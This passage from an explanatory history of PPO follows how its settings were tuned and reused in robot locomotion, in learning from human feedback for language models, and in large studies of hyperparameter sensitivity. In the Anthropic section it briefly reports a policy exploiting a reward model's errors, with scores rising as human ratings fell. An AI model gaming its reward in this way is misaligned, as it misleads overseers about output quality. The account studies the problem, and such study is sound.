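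1. The simulator ran 4,096 robots for 24 steps each, at 50 steps per simulated second, which produced 98,304 transitions. (A transition is one step's record of what the robot observed, what it did and what reward it received.)
2. PPO divided these into four minibatches of 24,576 transitions.
3. It made five passes through the data, for a total of 20 gradient steps, and then discarded the data.

The policy was ready after 1,500 rounds, which took less than 20 minutes on one GPU. Learning to walk on flat ground took less than four minutes. Earlier projects that trained four-legged robots for rough terrain had needed 12 to 120 hours, although their methods and tasks differed. During training, the researchers had randomized the ground's friction, added noise to the measurements and pushed the robots. The real ANYmal could then walk up and down stairs.

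Rudin and colleagues took their clipping range of 0.2, discount factor of 0.99 and λ of 0.95 from the first PPO experiments. However, the original 2,048 steps per robot would have produced more than 8 million transitions per round, so they had to make the runs much shorter. Learning suffered when the runs fell below about 25 steps, or half a second.

The advantage estimate helps explain this limit, because cutting off its sum of prediction errors after $n$ steps loses a share $(\gamma\lambda)^n$ of the total weight. For the first action in a run of 24 steps, the share is

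$$(0.99 \times 0.95)^{24} \approx 0.23$$

With four times as many robots and the same batch size, each robot takes only 6 steps, and the share rises to 0.69. The estimate then depends mainly on the value network's predictions, which are poor early in training.

Using too few robots also reduced performance slightly, probably because consecutive steps of the same robot are so similar. The best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 robots with batches of about 100,000 or 200,000 transitions. PPO therefore needed some new settings for massive parallelism, which later users could copy.

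Rudin and colleagues also found that results depended on how the program handled time limits. The simulator resets a robot after 20 seconds even if it is walking well. If the program treats this reset like a fall, the value network learns to predict no further reward, although the robot could have kept walking. Adding the value network's prediction of the missing rewards increased the total reward by 10% to 20%. Some popular PPO programs did not distinguish time limits from falls.

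### Adjusting the learning rate automatically

Rudin and colleagues did not use a fixed learning rate. Their program measures the KL divergence $D$ between the old and new policies and compares it with a target $D^*$, which they set to 0.01. It then changes the learning rate $\alpha$ by this rule:

$$
\alpha \leftarrow
\begin{cases}
\max(10^{-5},\ \alpha/1.5) & \text{if } D > 2D^* \\
\min(10^{-2},\ 1.5\,\alpha) & \text{if } D < D^*/2 \\
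\alpha & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

If the user starts with a learning rate ten times too high, six reductions make it about 11 times smaller. The program therefore corrects the mistake early in training, unless the first updates have already ruined the policy. Moving from one end of the allowed range to the other takes 18 adjustments. The rule can also lower the learning rate late in training, when a less random policy needs smaller updates.

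The user still has to choose $D^*$, but a good target is more likely to carry over to another robot than a good learning rate is, because KL divergence measures how much the policy's behaviour changes. The target of 0.01 equals TRPO's original limit. However, TRPO checks a step before accepting it, while this rule makes its adjustment only after the policy has changed.

Schulman and colleagues had already adjusted the learning rate to a KL target in their humanoid demonstration, and Rudin and colleagues credit Heess and colleagues with a similar approach. But the rule now became part of a widely used recipe for training robots to walk.

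This recipe worked on several robots. Rudin and colleagues trained an older version of ANYmal, and one carrying an arm that made it about 20% heavier, without changing the rewards or hyperparameters. For the much lighter A1, they changed the motor model, the torque penalties and the starting posture. The two-legged Cassie needed an extra reward for standing on one foot. Rudin and colleagues mention no changes to PPO for A1 or Cassie.

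That is direct evidence, at least for walking robots, that PPO combined with the learning rate rule needs little retuning. They did not compare the rule with a fixed learning rate or remove the clipping, so their results cannot show whether the rule or the clipping made the settings so easy to reuse.

### What it costs to throw data away

The same approach would be hopeless on a physical robot. Take a set-up with 8,192 simulated robots that each take 24 steps:

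$$8{,}192 \times 24 = 196{,}608 \text{ transitions per update}$$

This is the largest of the three batch sizes that Rudin and colleagues compared across different numbers of robots. Each simulated robot walks for only 0.48 seconds. One real robot, at 50 steps a second, would need

$$\frac{196{,}608}{50} \approx 3{,}932 \text{ seconds} \approx 66 \text{ minutes}$$

PPO would use the data from these 66 minutes of walking for one update and discard it. The robot would then have to walk for another 66 minutes with the new policy. A full training run of 1,500 updates would take 68 days, even with no pauses for charging or repairs.

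The run that produced the policy for the real ANYmal used batches half that size, about 147 million transitions in total. The table compares this run with one using a hypothetical algorithm that learns equally well from a tenth of the data.

| | Transitions | One real robot | Simulation on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 147 million | 34 days | Under 20 minutes |
| Imaginary algorithm | 14.7 million | 3.4 days | At least 2 minutes, if PPO takes 20 |

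The more sample-efficient algorithm saves a month on the real robot but at most 18 minutes in simulation, and it saves no time in simulation if it needs ten times as much computation per transition. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC usually need more computation per transition because they reuse old data, although later versions became competitive in parallel simulation.

Reusing data can also hurt learning. In small-scale tests for OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues found that using each sample two or three times could double the number of updates needed, which cancelled most of the saving in data. With eight uses, the system sometimes failed to learn a competent policy. They therefore aimed to use each sample about once and ran enough simulated games to make this possible.

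Researchers who trained on real robots chose algorithms other than PPO. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught the small four-legged robot Minitaur to walk with a sample-efficient method related to SAC. They pointed out that hyperparameters are easy to tune in simulation, but tuning them on a legged robot can be prohibitively expensive because repeated failures damage it. Their method was also meant to need minimal tuning for each task.

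PPO became standard in simulation, where tuning is easiest, which is a problem for the common explanation that it became popular because it works without careful tuning. In a simulator that trains a policy in 20 minutes, a user can try 72 settings in a day on a single GPU. Needing little tuning is most valuable on physical robots, where every failed setting wastes days and may break a robot's leg, but PPO needs too much data to be practical there.

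### Rewards, libraries and inherited settings

Even with fast training, researchers still had to design a reward. Rudin and colleagues used a weighted sum of nine terms. Two rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed and turning rate, and one for taking longer steps. The others penalised bouncing, tilting, abrupt joint movements, large torques, sudden changes in the policy's commands and collisions. With simple rewards, the robot always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low. The researchers had to tune the weights before the policy was fit for the real robot.

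An engineer tuning a reward may train dozens of policies with slightly different versions of it, and the learning rate rule probably helps the same hyperparameters work for each one. But this tuning also fits the reward to PPO, because the engineer keeps the reward weights that make PPO produce a good gait. Another algorithm might need different weights, so a later comparison on the finished reward favors PPO.

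Shared code gave PPO a similar advantage. Rudin and colleagues released their training program, and the laboratory's PPO implementation became a separate library called RSL-RL. A newcomer could download a simulated robot, a tuned reward and working PPO settings together. Anyone who preferred TRPO or SAC would first have had to write a fast GPU version and find suitable settings.

The inherited settings are still in use. *DexWeave* (2026), a project on humanoid robots that walk while handling objects, trains with four minibatches of 24,576 samples and adapts the learning rate to a KL target. Rudin and colleagues got minibatches of the same number and size from 4,096 robots running 24 steps each, so the numbers were probably passed down through shared code. They still work on a different robot and task, which suggests that the same PPO settings suit a wide range of problems and means that a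 user in 2026 can benefit from tuning that others did five years earlier.

Some projects use different numbers. *TopoRetarget* (2026), which trains robot hands to manipulate objects, also combines PPO with domain randomization, but it collects 163,840 samples per round, divides them into 32 minibatches and lists a learning rate of 0.0001.

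## 2017 to 2022: PPO becomes the standard for learning from human feedback

Engineers can calculate a robot's reward from measurements such as its speed and torques, but nobody has a formula for scoring the quality of a summary or the helpfulness of an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. By 2022 both OpenAI and Anthropic trained language models this way with PPO, although the method was first used with other algorithms.

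### The first experiments used TRPO and A2C

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the real reward. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. From these choices they trained a *reward model*, a network that gives each step a score. If the scores in clips A and B add up to $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

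$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the real reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, the one-legged hopper learned backflips, which are hard to write a reward for by hand.

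Christiano and colleagues trained the robots with TRPO and the Atari players with A2C. People kept making new comparisons during training, so the reward model kept changing. The researchers wanted methods robust to these changes, which led them to policy gradient methods in general. Their paper does not mention PPO, which OpenAI announced in July 2017.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" does not explain why policy gradient methods cope better with a changing reward model, but DQN's replay buffer is a likely reason. The buffer would contain scores from older versions of the reward model, and DQN's value estimates would reflect them even after people had corrected the model. A2C, TRPO and PPO all score each new batch with the latest reward model and then discard the batch, so the lack of a replay buffer favours PPO over DQN but not over TRPO or A2C.

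For both TRPO and A2C, Christiano and colleagues used settings that already worked well on ordinary tasks, changing only TRPO's entropy bonus because TRPO may explore too little when the reward is changing. They also rescaled the learned rewards to a constant spread, which removes one common reason for retuning. Both algorithms needed very little tuning in these first experiments of this kind, so difficulty with tuning probably does not explain the later switch to PPO.

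### A reward model for text

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with 774 million weights. The tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles or Reddit posts.

Labellers saw four outputs for each prompt and chose the best. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced one score for the whole text. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y_1$ to $y_4$, the predicted probability that a labeller chooses output $b$ is

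$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

If one output scores 1 and the other three score 0, the first has a 48% chance of being chosen. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so the researchers could shift all the scores equally without changing them. They shifted and rescaled the scores so that those for the original GPT-2's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

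Labellers preferred the model fine-tuned with 5,000 comparisons to the original on 88% of the happy continuations and 86% of the descriptive ones. The summaries were less successful. The models fine-tuned with 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because labellers could check copied sentences quickly.

### The reference penalty

A reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data. When Ziegler and colleagues let the policy pursue the score without restraint, it produced strings of repeated words that scored well and meant nothing. They therefore subtracted a *reference penalty* from the score:

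$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

$\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\rho$ is the language model it started from. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the KL divergence between the two. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.03 for the Reddit summaries and 0.1 for the news summaries.

Suppose the policy writes two summaries of 50 tokens each. Each token of summary A is about 1.49 times as likely under the policy as under the original model, which adds 0.4 to the logarithm. Each token of summary B is about 1.11 times as likely, which adds 0.1.

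| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the reward model | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 50 × 0.4 = 20 | 50 × 0.1 = 5 |
| Reward with β = 0.03 | 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 | 1.0 − 0.15 = 0.85 |
| Reward with β = 0.1 | 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

A is still slightly better with the smaller coefficient, but B is clearly better with the larger one, because A's higher score does not make up for its distance from the original model.

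PPO's clipping compares the policy with the version that gathered the current batch, so many small updates can add up to a large change. The reference penalty discourages this by comparing the policy with the same starting model throughout training.

Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

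$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

If the target is 10 and the policy has reached 12, then $e = 0.2$ and $\beta$ rises by 2%. This is the largest change allowed in one adjustment, so doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 adjustments. The user no longer has to find the right $\beta$, but still has to choose a target. Ziegler and colleagues used 10 for the happy continuations and 6 for the descriptive ones.

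### Text as a sequence of actions

To apply PPO, a program has to treat writing as a series of decisions:

1. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far.
2. The action is the next token, which the policy draws from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.
3. The program adds this token to the text, which gives the next state.
4. When the text is complete, the reward model scores it and the episode ends.

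The logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the program can apply the reference penalty token by token. With $\beta = 0.03$, the program subtracts $0.03 \times 0.4 = 0.012$ for each token of summary A and adds the score of 1.5 at the last token. The total is again 0.9.

The value network is used to estimate how much each token contributed to the final score. Suppose a summary begins "The concert was cancelled because of", and the value network predicts a final score of 0.4. The policy adds "rain", which agrees with the article, and the prediction rises to 0.9. With a discount factor of 1 and the same token penalty of 0.012, the prediction error is $-0.012 + 0.9 - 0.4 = 0.488$, which suggests that "rain" is a good choice before the summary is finished.

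Ziegler and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, instead of the 0.99 used for robots. A reader judges a summary as a whole, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the score at the end of a 50-token summary would count for only 61% at its first token. The task largely determines this setting, so changing it does not suggest that PPO was hard to tune.

Simulation helped PPO in robotics by making data easy to generate, and the same was partly true of learning from human feedback. Generating text is slow, because each token requires a pass through the language model, but asking people for comparisons is much more expensive. The style runs used 2 million continuations, which is 400 per human comparison in the runs with 5,000 comparisons. The reward model could score all of them without further human work, so discarding data, as PPO does, took more computing time but required no additional labels.

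### What the default settings show

Ziegler and colleagues took PPO from OpenAI's Baselines code. They set the learning rate, batch size, discount factor, and numbers of passes and minibatches, and kept "default values for the other parameters", which include the clipping range and $\lambda$.

The defaults worked on a very different problem from the one OpenAI had developed them for. The policy was much larger, had already learned to write, and received a score only at the end of each text. This is evidence that some of PPO's settings transfer between tasks. OpenAI's work on Dota 2 and the robot hand is further evidence, because the clipping range and $\lambda$ also stayed the same there.

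The learning rate was $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$ for the style tasks and half that for the summaries, roughly 20 to 40 times lower than the rates in the original PPO paper. Both values are $10^{-5}$ multiplied or divided by the square root of 2, which suggests that they come from a search over evenly spaced powers of 2. The researchers do not report how they found these values or how other learning rates performed, so a reader cannot tell whether PPO tolerated a wide range of them.

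In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO's results with the best possible ones. They replaced the human labellers with a program that rated how positive a text was, and used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Because they knew this reward exactly, they could estimate the highest average reward available at a given KL divergence. After 2 million continuations PPO was still well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. PPO's settings were therefore good enough to learn the task, but training was not especially efficient. The experiment did not include another reinforcement learning algorithm, so it does not show whether one would have done better or worse.

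### Why PPO suited language models

Ziegler and colleagues give no reason for choosing PPO, so the technical reasons that follow are a reconstruction.

Pretraining gives GPT-2 a policy, in the form of a probability for each possible next token, but DQN needs action values, which here are the expected final score after each token. PPO can start from the pretrained policy and improve it, whereas DQN would have to learn the values first. DQN's output layer could handle the 50,257 possible tokens, since GPT-2 already produces one number for each. However, DQN tends to overestimate values, and this would probably be worse with so many poorly trained estimates to choose from.

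DQN explores by sometimes choosing actions at random, which also suits text badly. At the 10% rate it ended with on Atari, only 8% of 24-token continuations would contain no random token, and a random token usually spoils a sentence. A language model explores by sampling from its own probabilities, which mostly produces sensible alternatives.

These problems could be overcome. Ziegler and colleagues credit the idea of the reference penalty to Natasha Jaques and her colleagues, who had fine-tuned dialogue models with a modified form of Q-learning, the family of methods that includes DQN. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one removes some of the difficulty of Q-learning, so value-based learning was a possible but less convenient choice in 2019.

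TRPO's second-order steps are harder to carry out on a very large network. Its conjugate gradient method has to store about four vectors, each with one number per weight. For a model with 774 million weights, each vector takes 3.1 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. That was manageable in 2019, especially as the optimiser normally used with PPO already stores two such vectors. For the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, each vector would take 700 gigabytes. TRPO's extra code would also have had to run on a model spread across many processors, while PPO could use the same kind of gradient code as ordinary language model training.

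Neither argument applies to A2C, which needs only gradients and works directly with token probabilities. Researchers had already used it to learn from human comparisons in 2017. Unlike A2C, PPO can take several gradient steps on each batch, which is useful when generating text is slow. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps per batch. This is a plausible reason to prefer PPO, but it became weaker when OpenAI later reduced the number of passes through each batch to one.

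### From Reddit summaries to InstructGPT

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit summaries with larger models and more careful labelling. Labellers preferred summaries from the team's model with 1.3 billion weights to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended the method to requests from OpenAI's customers, such as writing stories, answering questions and brainstorming. The models, called InstructGPT, learned first from answers written by people and then, using PPO, from a reward model's scores. Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

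The three OpenAI projects used these PPO settings:

| Setting | GPT-2, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the policy | 774 million | 1.3 or 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion |
| Outputs per run | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Outputs per round | 1,024 or 512 | 512 or 256 | 512 |
| Passes through each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ or 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ or 7 × 10⁻⁶ | Chosen by search |
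| Discount factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipping range ε | Default | Not listed | 0.2 |
| λ | Default | 0.95 | Not listed |
| Reference penalty β | 0.03, 0.1 or adjusted | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The values of $\beta$ are not strictly comparable, because only the GPT-2 project scaled its rewards to a variance of 1.

Stiennon and colleagues got good results from PPO with less tuning than they gave the supervised parts of the project. They chose PPO's learning rates from "small amounts of experimentation and rough model size extrapolation", but tried at least seven learning rates for each supervised model and each reward model, and between three and ten seeds for the reward models.

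This may be weaker support for the common explanation than it appears, because limited compute could also explain why the researchers did so little tuning. Fine-tuning the larger model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, so trying seven learning rates would have taken about 2,240. Researchers with enough compute for only a few runs will do little tuning whether or not the algorithm needs more. The good results show that a rough guess was adequate in this case, but not how far off it could have been and still worked.

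The GPT-2 project had used a shared network for the policy and the value estimates, but Stiennon and colleagues found that separate networks achieved clearly higher rewards. They explain that early value updates could otherwise damage the pretrained policy. Separate networks need more memory, but they let the value network start as a copy of the reward model. PPO's original developers had listed shared networks among the things TRPO handles badly, but by 2020 OpenAI's language researchers no longer needed PPO's advantage there.

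They also compared PPO with *best-of-N*, which generates $N$ summaries and keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model, without any reinforcement learning. At the same average score, labellers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the supervised model. PPO is more practical because its extra computation happens during training, whereas best-of-N has to generate $N$ summaries for every request.

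### InstructGPT's searches

Ouyang and colleagues report the most about tuning. For the two smaller model sizes, they tried learning rates from $2.55 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2.55 \times 10^{-5}$. Ordinary PPO diverged in every run with a rate above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$, which is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

For a model with 1.3 billion weights, Stiennon and colleagues had used a learning rate of $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, well inside the range where InstructGPT's runs diverged. The tasks and several other settings differed, which may explain why the earlier rate worked, so a user could not safely copy the learning rate from one OpenAI project to the next, even for a model of the same size.

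PPO became less sensitive to the learning rate when Ouyang and colleagues mixed in *pretraining gradients*, which also train the model to predict ordinary text. They added these because PPO had made the models worse at some standard language tests. Raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value did not solve that problem. The same coefficient for the pretraining gradients, 27.8, worked well for models from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, but it is a setting for an addition to PPO rather than for PPO itself.

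The searches also covered the reference penalty and the batch size. A $\beta$ of 0 or 2 gave poor results, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. The best batch size was 512, out of five tried between 64 and 1,024. For the largest model, the researchers were able to try only two learning rates. InstructGPT therefore used tuned settings for PPO rather than the defaults, although the search was fairly small and the clipping range was still the usual 0.2.

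Clipping may have had little effect on InstructGPT's training. The program divided each batch of 512 outputs into eight minibatches and used each one once. Clipping has no effect on the first minibatch of a round, and only seven small updates preceded the last. PPO used this way is close to A2C, and the reference penalty and low learning rate probably did much to keep the policy stable. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a version without clipping, which would have shown whether it mattered.

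### Anthropic's assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic also used PPO in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), on models with up to 52 billion weights. Unlike OpenAI, they skipped supervised training on human-written answers. In the last phase of the project, they updated the reward model and the policy about once a week, using comparisons of answers from the newest policies.

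Bai and colleagues found that, during much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They saw this pattern in all their runs, which suggests that training was fairly predictable. If the pattern holds, doubling the reward gain requires about four times the KL divergence.

A high reward could still be misleading. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the models to train the policy. The two models agreed well for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a more extreme case, where further training raised the predicted score while people liked the summaries less. Better PPO settings cannot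 fully solve this problem, because an algorithm that optimises a faulty reward more effectively may sooner reach the point where further training makes the outputs worse.

### Precedent and shared authors

The papers suggest that precedent was one reason for using PPO. Stiennon and colleagues describe their approach as similar to the GPT-2 project's, and Ouyang and colleagues write that they used PPO "following" Stiennon and colleagues. These OpenAI papers compare their PPO models with supervised models, untuned models and best-of-N, but not with models trained using TRPO, A2C or another reinforcement learning algorithm.

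Many of the same people worked on these projects. Alec Radford worked on the PPO paper, the Baselines code, GPT-2 and the first two papers on fine-tuning language models with human feedback. John Schulman, PPO's lead author, joined the InstructGPT project. Paul Christiano worked on the 2017 experiments and all three later OpenAI papers. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the 2017 experiments and GPT-2 before co-writing Anthropic's paper. Anthropic's choice of PPO therefore does not show that a second laboratory independently compared the options and reached the same conclusion.

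Christiano, Amodei and Brown used TRPO and A2C in 2017 but had switched to PPO by 2019, so personal habit cannot fully explain the choice. In the meantime, PPO had become OpenAI's default algorithm, with maintained code and colleagues who knew how to use it. That seems the most likely cause of the switch, though none of the researchers says so.

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers working on learning from human feedback changed the parts of their method that seemed to limit their results. They changed how they collected labels, separated the policy and value networks, and added pretraining gradients. Ziegler and colleagues thought the quality of the human data was the main limit on their results, which gave later researchers a reason to spend money on labelling before testing other algorithms. PPO had to work reasonably well without much tuning to stay in use, but it did not have to be easier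 to tune than A2C or TRPO, because nobody in these projects reported trying those algorithms on the same task.

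## 2020 to 2025: measuring how much tuning PPO needs

By 2020 many people used PPO, but the evidence that it needed little tuning came mainly from researchers who had tried a few settings and found some that worked. Several groups then trained thousands of policies with different settings, first to find good values and later to measure how much the settings affected the results.

### Testing more than 50 choices

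At Google, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, from the policy's objective to its initial weights. They trained over 250,000 agents on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. (Marcin Andrychowicz was also the first author of OpenAI's paper on the robot hand.)

Drawing every choice at random produced little or no learning. One value on the wrong scale can prevent learning, and with so many choices, a random draw usually contains at least one such value. If each of 50 choices had a 5% chance of taking a value that prevents learning, only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, of the draws would avoid them all.

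The researchers therefore divided the choices into eight groups and randomised one group at a time, along with the learning rate. They kept everything else close to OpenAI's default PPO settings, so their results apply to configurations close to one that already worked. They scored each configuration on its average return during training and mostly compared the 95th percentiles of these scores, which is roughly what a user could expect from the best of 20 random tries.

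One group of experiments compared PPO with five other policy objectives. These included the plain policy gradient and two methods, AWR and V-MPO, that make past actions more likely and give far more weight to those with high advantages. On each task, the researchers trained agents with 2,000 random combinations of objective, learning rate, number of passes through the data and the objective's own settings. PPO scored highest on four tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah.

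The program drew each objective's settings at random, which put objectives that needed careful tuning at a disadvantage. When Andrychowicz and colleagues instead compared the objectives at their best settings, PPO still led on Ant and Humanoid but was only one of the best on the other three tasks. Part of PPO's lead on Hopper and Walker2d with random settings therefore seems to come from being less sensitive to how they are chosen.

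This evidence is weak, however, because the ranges were unequal. PPO's clipping range varied by a factor of 5, from 0.1 to 0.5, while AWR's main setting varied by a factor of 3,000 and V-MPO's by 10,000. A random draw was therefore much more likely to give AWR or V-MPO an unsuitable value. The remaining choices stayed near OpenAI's PPO defaults, which may also have helped PPO.

The 95th percentile also depends only on an algorithm's best few settings. PPO had 60 combinations of settings (four clipping ranges, five learning rates and three numbers of passes), so it could score well even if only about three of them did. The 95th percentile is useful to somebody who can try 20 settings, but it doesn't measure how well a first attempt would go.

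Trying more combinations could raise scores a great deal. Across all six objectives, the 95th percentile on Humanoid was 1,630, and the best of the 2,000 combinations scored 3,435. On Walker2d the figures were 565 and 1,351. Some of that gap must be luck, since each score came from three seeds.

### Which settings mattered most

The experiments led to these recommendations:

| Setting | Recommendation | Reason |
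|---|---|---|
| Clipping range ε | Start with 0.25 | 0.2 and 0.3 did reasonably well on every task, but 0.1 or 0.5 was better on some |
| λ | 0.9 | Worked well on every task |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | Worked well on every task, though results depend strongly on it |
| Discount factor γ | Start with 0.99 and tune for each task | One of the most important settings |
| Initial weights of the policy's last layer | 100 times smaller than usual | Small weights here raised Humanoid's score by 66% |
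| Initial standard deviation of actions | Tune if possible | 0.5 was best on every task except Hopper |
| Observation normalisation | Always use it | Crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Normalisation of the value network's targets | Test on each task | Crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, harmful on Walker2d |
| Width of the policy network | Tune for each task | A width that is too small or too large can cause a big drop |

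The clipping range, λ and the learning rate each have a value that worked on all five tasks, which supports PPO's reputation for needing little tuning. Other settings, such as the discount factor, network width and initial policy, needed tuning on each task, but TRPO users have to choose these too, so they are no reason to prefer one algorithm over the other.

The importance of the initial policy surprised the researchers, because papers on reinforcement learning rarely mention it. Training went faster when the robot's first actions were small, centred on zero and nearly the same in every posture. OpenAI's code encouraged this by giving the policy network's last layer small initial weights. Someone who wrote PPO from the published description would probably have missed this detail and might have blamed the learning rate for slow training.

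Not all of OpenAI's implementation details helped. Value clipping made results worse, whereas Engstrom and colleagues had found only that it didn't help. Normalising advantages within each minibatch made little difference, and gradient clipping improved results slightly, whatever the threshold.

Performance fell sharply on some tasks as the number of parallel simulations rose, probably because each simulation then contributed fewer steps. The standard configuration in these experiments divided 2,048 steps among 256 simulations, or 8 steps each. Rudin and colleagues later used three times as many steps per simulation for ANYmal. The recommended values may therefore not suit other set-ups.

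### Turning sensitivity into a number

Andrychowicz and colleagues looked for good values. Adkins and colleagues wanted to measure how much an algorithm relies on having different values for each task. They first put all tasks on a common scale. A score of 0 on a task corresponds to the 5th percentile of all the results on it, and a score of 1 to the 95th percentile. If $S(e,h)$ is the score on task $e$ with hyperparameter setting $h$, and there are $M$ tasks, the hyperparameter sensitivity is

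$$\Phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{e} \max_h S(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{M}\sum_{e} S(e,h)$$

The first term is the average score when the user picks the best setting for each task. The second is the average score of the best single setting. Here is an example with two tasks and two settings:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Setting B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
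| Best setting for each task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

Tuning for each task gives 0.85, and the best single setting, B, gives 0.70. The sensitivity is $0.85 - 0.70 = 0.15$.

Low sensitivity does not by itself make an algorithm good, since one that scored 0.3 on both tasks with every setting would have a sensitivity of 0. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity against tuned performance instead of ranking algorithms by sensitivity alone. Low sensitivity and poor performance occurred together in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, where the average SAC run was fairly stable across the settings but performed poorly.

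### 4.3 million runs of PPO

They then applied the measure to PPO. They searched over four hyperparameters with five values each, which gives $5^4 = 625$ settings: λ, the entropy coefficient, and separate learning rates for the policy and value networks. They ran every setting 200 times on each of five simulated bodies, for seven versions of PPO:

$$625 \times 200 \times 5 \times 7 = 4{,}375{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

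For PPO without any normalisation, these settings were best:

| Task | λ | Entropy coefficient | Policy learning rate | Value learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Swimmer | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The same policy learning rate was best on four of the five tasks, while the best entropy coefficient varied by a factor of 100. However, the search tried learning rates a factor of ten apart, so it could not detect whether one task needed a rate two or three times higher than another. It also tried no value of λ above 0.9, while PPO usually uses 0.95.

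The other six versions each added one form of normalisation, which people often claim makes reinforcement learning easier to tune. Some of these forms came from DreamerV3, a newer algorithm designed to work on many tasks without retuning.

| Addition to PPO | Tuned performance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising advantages within each minibatch | Rose | Rose by less than performance |
| Dividing advantages by the spread of returns (two versions) | Rose | Rose by more than performance |
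| Compressing the value network's targets with a logarithm | Fell | May have risen slightly |
| Normalising or compressing observations (two versions) | Hardly changed | May have fallen slightly |

No version improved both measures. All three forms of advantage normalisation raised performance but also made PPO depend more on having the right settings for each task.

Some kinds of normalisation can still help a user who never tunes, because the score of the best single setting equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity. If normalisation raised the tuned score in the earlier example from 0.85 to 0.95 and the sensitivity from 0.15 to 0.20, the best single setting would still improve from 0.70 to 0.75. Normalising advantages within each minibatch, as OpenAI's PPO code does, similarly raised the sensitivity but improved the best single setting. Dividing by the spread of returns made the best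 single setting worse.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalising observations was crucial on four of five tasks. The later results of Adkins and colleagues conflict with this finding. In their study, PPO's best average return on HalfCheetah was 2,306 with observation normalisation and 2,312 without it. The two groups used different simulators. Adkins and colleagues also retuned all four hyperparameters for each version, which may have compensated for the missing normalisation.

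Their exact figures shifted when they left out one task at a time, but the comparison between the versions stayed mostly the same. They were surprised that five such similar tasks, all involving simulated bodies learning to move, were enough to reveal substantial sensitivity.

### How many settings need tuning

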